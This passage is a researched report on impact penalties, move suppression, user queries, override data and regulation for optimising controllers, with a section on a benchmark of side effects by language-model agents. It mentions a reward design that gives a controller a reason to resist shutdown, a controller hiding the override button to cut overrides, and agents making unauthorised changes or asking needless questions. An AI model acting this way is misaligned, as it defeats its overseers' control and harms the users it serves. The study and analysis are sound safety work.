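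On a grid, the inaction baseline could encourage harmful offsetting. An agent that reconnected a town could reduce its penalty by cutting the town off again. Moving a line back to its usual busbar after an overload would also reduce the penalty, but operators would welcome that.

Lindner and colleagues say the difference depends on whether a change was the purpose of the task or only a means to it. They suggest using a causal model to protect the effects of reaching the goal. But a grid agent never reaches a final goal, and they leave such tasks as an open problem. The agent could instead receive a reward for as long as the town has power, but that would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

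### Effects that arrive later

Lindner and colleagues object that AUP simulates an action's delayed effects as if the agent did nothing afterwards, which leaves out any later steps the agent has planned. In their example, the agent can jump, but the simulation leaves out its preparation for landing. Likewise, a cooling controller might let a building warm up at two o'clock and plan to cool it again by five. If doing nothing means keeping the last setting, the simulated building stays hot all evening and the penalty is too high.

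Real grids sometimes improve only after several steps. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* reports such a case on a European grid, where the overloads after a single failure could total 1,269 MW. No single line disconnection or substation split helped, but splitting two substations reduced the total to 163 MW. A controller that simulated one split and then stopped would predict no improvement, or even a worse grid. If its auxiliary goals included keeping lines within their limits, the penalty might prevent it from making the first split.

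Lindner and colleagues recommend that the simulation follow the agent's own policy after the first action. This would count the benefit of the second split, but it assumes the agent can finish. If an operator or a communication fault stopped the agent halfway, the grid might be worse off than before.

Naiff and Goel discuss comparing a whole plan with doing nothing over a fixed period. The agent could then make a temporary change and reverse it without a lasting penalty. But if the period ended at five o'clock, the cooling controller could use up the evening's supply without penalty.

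### Setting the weight when conditions change

A penalty weight that works on an ordinary day can fail in a heatwave. With a 24°C baseline and *λ* = 1, the cooling controller chooses 26°C. If the price of electricity triples during a heatwave, the savings rise to 12 units at 26°C and 21 units at 28°C, while the penalties stay the same. The controller then chooses 28°C at a time when the heat may be most dangerous.

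The penalty also depends on the choice of units. If the designer measured the evening's cooling in units a tenth as large, the values would become 100, 100 and 120. The penalty for 28°C would rise from 9 to 27, and the controller would choose that temperature only if *λ* were below 0.12 instead of 0.43. Dividing the whole penalty by its baseline total, as the scaled version of AUP does, would not correct the balance between the two goals.

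Changing the weight on an impact penalty cannot correct a measure that treats harmful and harmless changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. With a high weight, it shuts the plant down, and with a lower one it may still release the poison. On a power grid, a penalty on megawatts changed would treat a 10 MW cut to a hospital's supply the same as a 10 MW reduction in a gas plant's output.

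Very detailed measures cause a different problem. Switching one line changes the flow on many others, so a penalty on every change in flow could outweigh the benefit of almost any useful action. Lindner and colleagues warn that in sensitive systems like this, an agent may do nothing unless the penalty is weighted so lightly that it no longer prevents harmful side effects.

### Whose losses the penalty counts

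Suppose the building's owner installs a stronger chiller that can always bring the temperature back to 24°C within an hour. The first auxiliary value is now 10 at every temperature. The penalty for 26°C falls to zero, and the penalty for 28°C falls from 9 to 2, with the remaining 2 coming from the fuller tank. With *λ* = 1, the controller now chooses 28°C instead of 26°C. The penalty for 28°C is lower because the controller loses less of its ability to reverse the heat, although the people inside feel that heat just as much as before.

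*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proposes first ruling out actions that are unacceptable for the person in the system's care, then letting the system pursue its own objective among the rest. In the cooling example, this could mean ruling out temperatures above 25°C for a tenant with a heart condition, but the designer would have to know about the tenant.

### Move suppression and ramp limits

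Engineers have long used simpler ways to limit change. Many industrial plants use model predictive control, in which a controller predicts the results of a series of future adjustments, makes only the first one and then recalculates. According to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and tuning of a three-term DMC*, most versions minimise

*q* × (distance from target)² + *r* × (change in setting)²

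added up over the prediction period. The second term is called move suppression, and a larger *r* makes the controller adjust more slowly. It resembles a stepwise impact penalty in which doing nothing means keeping the last setting, except that it measures changes to the controls and not to the world. Some controllers add a fixed reference point. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Damping IBR-Induced SSOs* (2026), which concerns oscillations on power grids, also gives a weight to the size of the control signal itself.

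Engineers can also set a ramp limit, a maximum change per step. Power stations have such limits because they can't change their output instantly. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of simulated tests for learned controllers, penalises an agent in proportion to how far it tries to exceed a plant's ramp limit.

Suppose a controller is to raise a building's temperature from 24°C to 28°C to save energy, and the building reaches each new setting within the hour. For simplicity, the controller with move suppression optimises only one step ahead and gives both terms equal weight.

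| | Noon | 1 p.m. | 2 p.m. | 3 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 24°C | 28°C | 28°C | 28°C | 28°C |
| Move suppression | 24°C | 26°C | 27°C | 27.5°C | 27.8°C |
| Ramp limit of 1°C an hour | 24°C | 25°C | 26°C | 27°C | 28°C |

Both methods give the occupants more time to notice the change and object, but by four o'clock the building is as hot, or nearly as hot, as it would have been without them. The methods would also slow the return to 24°C if someone fell ill.

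These methods mainly protect equipment and keep the system stable. *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control* (2026) controls surging flow in pipes and penalises rapid valve movements, which can make pressure swings worse. The penalty's weight may have little to do with users. *Move suppression calculations for well conditioned MPC* calculates the weight needed to keep the controller's equations numerically well behaved. Zhu and colleagues add a third term that penalises changes in the output, such as the building's temperature. This can improve both performance and robustness, but a slow rise to a harmful temperature still incurs little penalty.

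Ramp limits can protect the public when a rapid change is itself dangerous, as it may have been when Spain's renewable plants suddenly cut their output just before the blackout. But the same kind of limit could delay an emergency correction.

### Returning a grid to its usual layout

Grid operators also compare the network with a fixed reference, usually a layout with every substation fully connected. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes this layout as resilient, and its agent returns to it automatically when the lines are safely loaded.

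Whether it works better to leave a power grid alone in safe conditions or to restore its original layout seems to depend on the grid. In tests by Marchesini and colleagues, leaving the 14-substation grid alone worked better with all three learning algorithms they tried. On three harder tasks with 36 or 118 substations, restoring the layout worked better in all nine comparisons.

Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, came closest to testing an impact penalty on a grid. They trained some agents only to keep spare capacity on the lines. They gave others the same goal but also penalised them for changing substations from the default layout and for switching often. The table gives the share of a simulated week that each kind of agent kept a five-substation grid running.

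| Random line failures | Spare capacity only | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66% | 94.83% |
| Up to two a day | 58.61% | 97.68% |
| Up to four a day | 66.47% | 90.33% |

The penalties seem to have helped, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Lautenbacher and colleagues trained several agents with different penalty weights in each run and kept the one that survived longest, which favours the penalised group. They used only two test weeks, and the agents without penalties survived longer with four failures a day than with two, which suggests that the results varied a lot by chance.

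The two penalties can also conflict. When the penalty on switching is high, an agent may leave an altered layout in place because restoring it takes another switch. Lautenbacher and colleagues found this trade-off. Operators at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, care about both kinds of change. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of split substations and the distance between successive layouts among TenneT's aims. The paper's planning program optimises neither directly, but it limits each layout to three altered substations and offers plans with different numbers of changes per day.

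Operators can also weigh the extra changes themselves instead of relying on a fixed *λ*. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* describes a second grid with 2,637 MW of potential overloads. Disconnecting two lines reduced this to 918 MW, and splitting two substations as well reduced it to 905 MW. The further 13 MW reduction was barely larger than a typical forecast error, so operators would probably choose the simpler plan.

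A reference layout can become outdated. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) simulated a 118-bus grid and found that the original layout was cheapest in 265 of 365 time steps, while two alternatives were cheapest in the rest. Switching between the three saved only 0.016 per cent compared with keeping the original. After the researchers added one large customer, an alternative layout was cheapest more often than the original.

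Keeping a grid close to its usual, fully connected layout doesn't protect against every danger. Before the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators reconnected lines, which brought the grid closer to that layout but also raised the voltage. An agent penalised only for departing from the layout would have had no reason to avoid reconnecting them.

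## Finding omitted costs through overrides, questions and audits

Designers who can't list every harm in advance can start with an incomplete objective and keep correcting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how a fixed objective drives the quantities it omits to their limits. They also prove that people can keep gaining if a designer updates the objective at regular intervals.

### Updating the objective

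At each interval, the designer checks the state of the world and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the controller off. Each objective can still cover only some of the attributes that people value. The designer picks those with the highest sensitivity, where a little more of the shared resource would now do the most good.

In the content recommender described earlier, people value four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective can cover two of them, and the system starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The controller raises revenue and engagement, first at the expense of well-being, then of diversity.

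| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best moment to intervene | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| No intervention, well-being used up | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7 | 0 | 17.1 |
| No intervention, final state | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At the best moment, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. An objective that can include only two attributes can then no longer guarantee an improvement, although the best possible total is 20. To get closer to 20, the designer also has to hold every attribute outside the objective fixed. The next objective can then cover only well-being and diversity, the most and least sensitive attributes. Trading one for the other until both are 5.7 raises the total to 19.7, and with further trades of this kind it approaches 20.

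The guarantee requires that the controller waste nothing, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the objective. A wasteful controller could greatly reduce well-being for a trivial gain in revenue before anyone reacted, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

The controller must also change the world only a little between reviews, and it must not obstruct the designer's changes. If a building's summer temperature creeps up by 0.1°C a week, it rises by about 0.4°C between monthly reviews and about 5°C between yearly ones.

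The hardest condition to meet in practice is for the designer to see every attribute, including the omitted ones, and know which matter most at that moment. Designers often omit a cost because nobody measures it, so they first need a way to discover that it exists.

### Overrides and complaints

Overrides are an easy way to detect a cost that the controller omits. A household that accepts 77°F but turns the cooling back up at 79°F has shown roughly how much heat it will tolerate. In the study of thermostat programmes mentioned earlier, up to 30 per cent of households overrode the settings.

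The override rate can still be a poor estimate of how many people suffer. Suppose a utility raises the temperature in 1,000 homes, and 300 of them become too hot for someone inside. In 60 of those homes the landlord controls the thermostat, in 90 nobody knows how to override it, and in 60 the occupants put up with the heat. Occupants override the change in the other 90, and also in 70 homes where the heat was only a minor annoyance.

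The utility sees 160 overrides, a rate of 16 per cent, when 30 per cent of homes are too hot. If it then excuses those 160 homes from future events, the next event may produce no overrides while 210 homes are still too hot.

The utility could telephone people who did not override to find out who was too hot. If it called 100 of the remaining 840 homes at random, it would reach about 25 where someone was too hot. Even if the share were only 3 per cent, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one. The calls work only if people answer honestly, and someone who is ill may be the least likely to pick up.

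Adding the number of overrides to the controller's objective would be risky. If the controller also ran the thermostat's display, it could reduce overrides by making the override button harder to find instead of making rooms cooler. A designer could check indoor temperature readings, which are harder to influence that way, to see whether homes had become cooler as overrides fell.

Complaints can reveal harms when users can't override the controller. In Pittsburgh, they led engineers to adjust the walk signals near Bakery Square. But a pedestrian who waits 20 seconds longer each morning may never complain, because that requires noticing the longer wait, suspecting the signals and finding out whom to tell.

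### Asking which things may change

A controller can also ask users questions before it does any harm. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent that is allowed to change some features of its surroundings but has no instructions about others. It leaves those others unchanged unless the user permits a change. Since users won't answer hundreds of questions, the agent has to choose a few.

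Suppose a cooling controller has no instructions about three features: the temperature of the meeting rooms, the water level in a storage tank and the brightness of the lobby lights. It can ask about one of them.

| Plan | Features it changes | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | €10 |
| B | Tank | €16 |
| C | Meeting rooms | €22 |
| D | Meeting rooms and tank | €26 |
| E | Meeting rooms and lights | €21 |

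The controller first finds the plans that would be best under some set of permissions. It discards plan E because plan C saves more and changes less. No other plan involves the lights, so asking about them would be useless.

Next, the controller calculates the worst-case loss from each remaining question. If it asks about the tank, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed warmer meeting rooms. The controller then has to use plan A and misses the €12 it could have saved with plan C. If it asks about the meeting rooms, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed a change to the tank, and the controller misses €6. It therefore asks about the meeting rooms, because that question has the smaller worst-case loss, or regret.

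If the user agrees, the controller uses plan C. It is still not allowed to touch the tank, because nobody has given permission. The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of features, and much of the paper is about how to find the best questions without checking every combination.

This method prevents side effects only on features that the program represents. A controller with no variable for humidity can't query users about it. The answer also depends on who is asked, since a building manager who pays the electricity bill may permit warmer meeting rooms when the people who work in them would refuse. A yes-or-no answer doesn't limit the size of the change, so permission to warm a room by 1°C could become permission to warm it by 5°C unless the designer treats these as separate features.

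### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

People have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a controller arrives. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Rohin Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this to infer what people care about without asking them. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

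Their algorithm simulates how people with different preferences would have acted in the past, and favours the preferences most likely to have produced the present state. For example, suppose someone has crossed the room ten times. A person who didn't care about the vase would take the direct route half the time, breaking the vase, so the chance of it surviving all ten crossings would be 1 in 1,024. A person who cared would always leave it intact. If both kinds of person seemed equally likely at first, the intact vase makes it almost certain that this person cares.

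The inference gives no information about things that people had no chance to change. In one simulated room, a vase was too far away for the person to reach in the time available. Its survival was therefore no evidence that anyone valued it, and the robot did not avoid breaking it. Relative reachability, the impact measure described earlier, would have protected the vase because breaking it is irreversible.

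Many people in real buildings have little control over their surroundings, so the state of a building, like overrides, mostly reflects the wishes of people who were able to act on them. Where a landlord sets the thermostat, desk fans would be better evidence of what office staff want than the temperature is, but a controller could use that evidence only if it could detect the fans.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

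A controller can also learn from feedback how bad a known side effect is. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), an agent learns a separate penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration. The designer sets a slack, the amount of performance on the main task that the agent may give up to reduce side effects. If the best cooling plan saves €100 a day and the slack is €10, the controller looks for the least harmful plan that saves at least €90.

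The slack is easier for an owner to understand than a penalty weight because it is an amount of money. But it also limits how much the controller can protect the occupants: if avoiding heat in the bedrooms costs €15 a day and the slack is less than that, the controller can't avoid all of it, however much they object.

People can give feedback by approving an action, correcting it or demonstrating a better one. A correction carries more information than a simple no, but takes more effort. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that first selects the situations where feedback seems most important. It then picks the form of feedback expected to teach the agent most, allowing for the effort involved and the chance that the person will reply in that form. In simulations, the method needed less feedback to learn to avoid side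 effects.

Considering how likely people are to reply makes efficient use of their time. But a system that serves thousands of homes could direct most of its questions to the people who answer most readily and learn little about the others. A designer could counter this by reserving some questions for households that rarely reply.

### Harm that success scores miss

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often language-model agents cause side effects while completing a task. Its test, SABench, has 201 office tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions, checks whether they met the goal and separately flags any change not on the list.

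In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. The office system also contains a support ticket about the same problem. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply and then added an unrequested comment to the ticket. They would have received full marks on a test of task success.

Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the goal. The second group includes every run of 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, because these tasks have no goal conditions and the program counts all their runs as successes. In one of these tasks, for instance, two emails might fit the user's description, and the agent is supposed to ask which one the user means before it changes anything.

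| | Runs | Goal met | Unauthorised change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requests | 495 | 495 (by default) | 192 | 192 |
| Clear requests | 1,716 | 1,477 | 145 | 60 |
| All | 2,211 | 1,972 | 337 | 252 |

For clear requests, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1 per cent) included an unauthorised change. Those 60 were about two fifths of all clear-request runs with unauthorised changes, and a tester who investigated only failed tasks would have missed them.

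Success rates were also a poor guide to which model was safer. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. Newer models have since appeared, and rates measured on office work would not apply to a power grid. A building's owner could still use the method by listing which conditions a controller may change and checking the controller's records against that list.

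People may disagree about what belongs on the list. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes without knowing how the program had classified them. In 28 cases, there was no majority either way. In the other 78, the majority matched the program's classification 72 times. The remaining six were changes that the program had flagged but the majority considered acceptable.

The same study tested an instruction to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. The test covered the 45 ambiguous tasks and 70 clear ones. The completion rates in the table exclude the ambiguous tasks, because those count as completed by default.

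| Model | Unauthorised changes, normal | Unauthorised changes, asking first | Clear tasks completed, normal | Clear tasks completed, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 93% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 90% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 96% | 74% |

Asking first prevented at least half of the unauthorised changes, but the agents also asked many unnecessary questions. The completion rates somewhat overstate the downside of asking, since nobody answered the questions, and a real user could have replied and let the agent finish. Even quick replies would be too slow for a controller that acts every five minutes, so it would need permission in advance.

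### Regulators' questions to utilities

Users can report a cost, but usually only the owner or a regulator can make the controller count it. American regulators have just begun to ask where utilities use AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that by August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry, which covered forecasting, buying power and planning.

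On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The audit covers gas, water and electricity utilities (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). Utilities must list every use of AI and disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with accepted standards for managing AI. It will use the reports to decide what further rules are needed.

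The commission defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. Read literally, this could include conventional dispatch software. But according to Utility Dive, the risks the regulators name are mostly malfunctions and attacks, such as fabricated output, wrong settings and cyberattacks. They also name algorithmic bias, which could cover outages that repeatedly affect the same town. A controller that works as designed but leaves out a cost fits the list less well.

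An inventory entry such as "AI for demand response" would not reveal an omitted cost either. To find one, the commission would need the controller's objective, weights and constraints, and records of what happened to users before and after it was installed. The commission could then ask, for example, why a utility's objective includes megawatts saved but its records contain no indoor temperatures.

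Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked the state's regulator for a similar review. They want details of each system, the level of human oversight and the outside suppliers, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, argued that savings must not weaken safety, reliability or consumer protections.

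Many utilities may be unable to answer detailed questions. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, unsupported by a survey. But missing records limited the Iberian investigation, where the panel lacked the data to explain why some plants had disconnected.

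### Reliability standards and the EU AI Act

Existing rules already penalise companies for some of the omitted costs they cause. Plants that have sold a promise of capacity face financial penalties if they fail to deliver during a shortage, including, according to Mondaq's legal summary, when an AI system's bidding or scheduling caused the failure. NERC's mandatory reliability standards also carry penalties for unintentional violations, although it is unsettled whether regulators would treat an AI system's decision exactly like a person's. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations offers guidance but adds no binding requirements.

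NERC's security standards require companies to control and assess changes to systems with access to critical grid equipment. Mondaq warns that this may be difficult when a company updates its AI models often. Companies could also use these assessments to review the controller's objective. But reliability standards protect the high-voltage grid, so a controller can comply with all of them and still leave a bedroom too hot.

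The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its high-risk category includes systems used as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and design the systems to record events automatically and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

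Many optimising controllers may fall outside this category. The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A program that decides which power stations run does not easily fit that description. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some conventional optimisation software from the definition of AI, though it can omit the same costs as a learned controller.

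The Act also requires public bodies, and some private companies that provide public services, to assess who a high-risk system is likely to harm before they use it. This assessment could reveal an omitted cost while the objective is still easy to change, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure systems, including those for electricity and road traffic.
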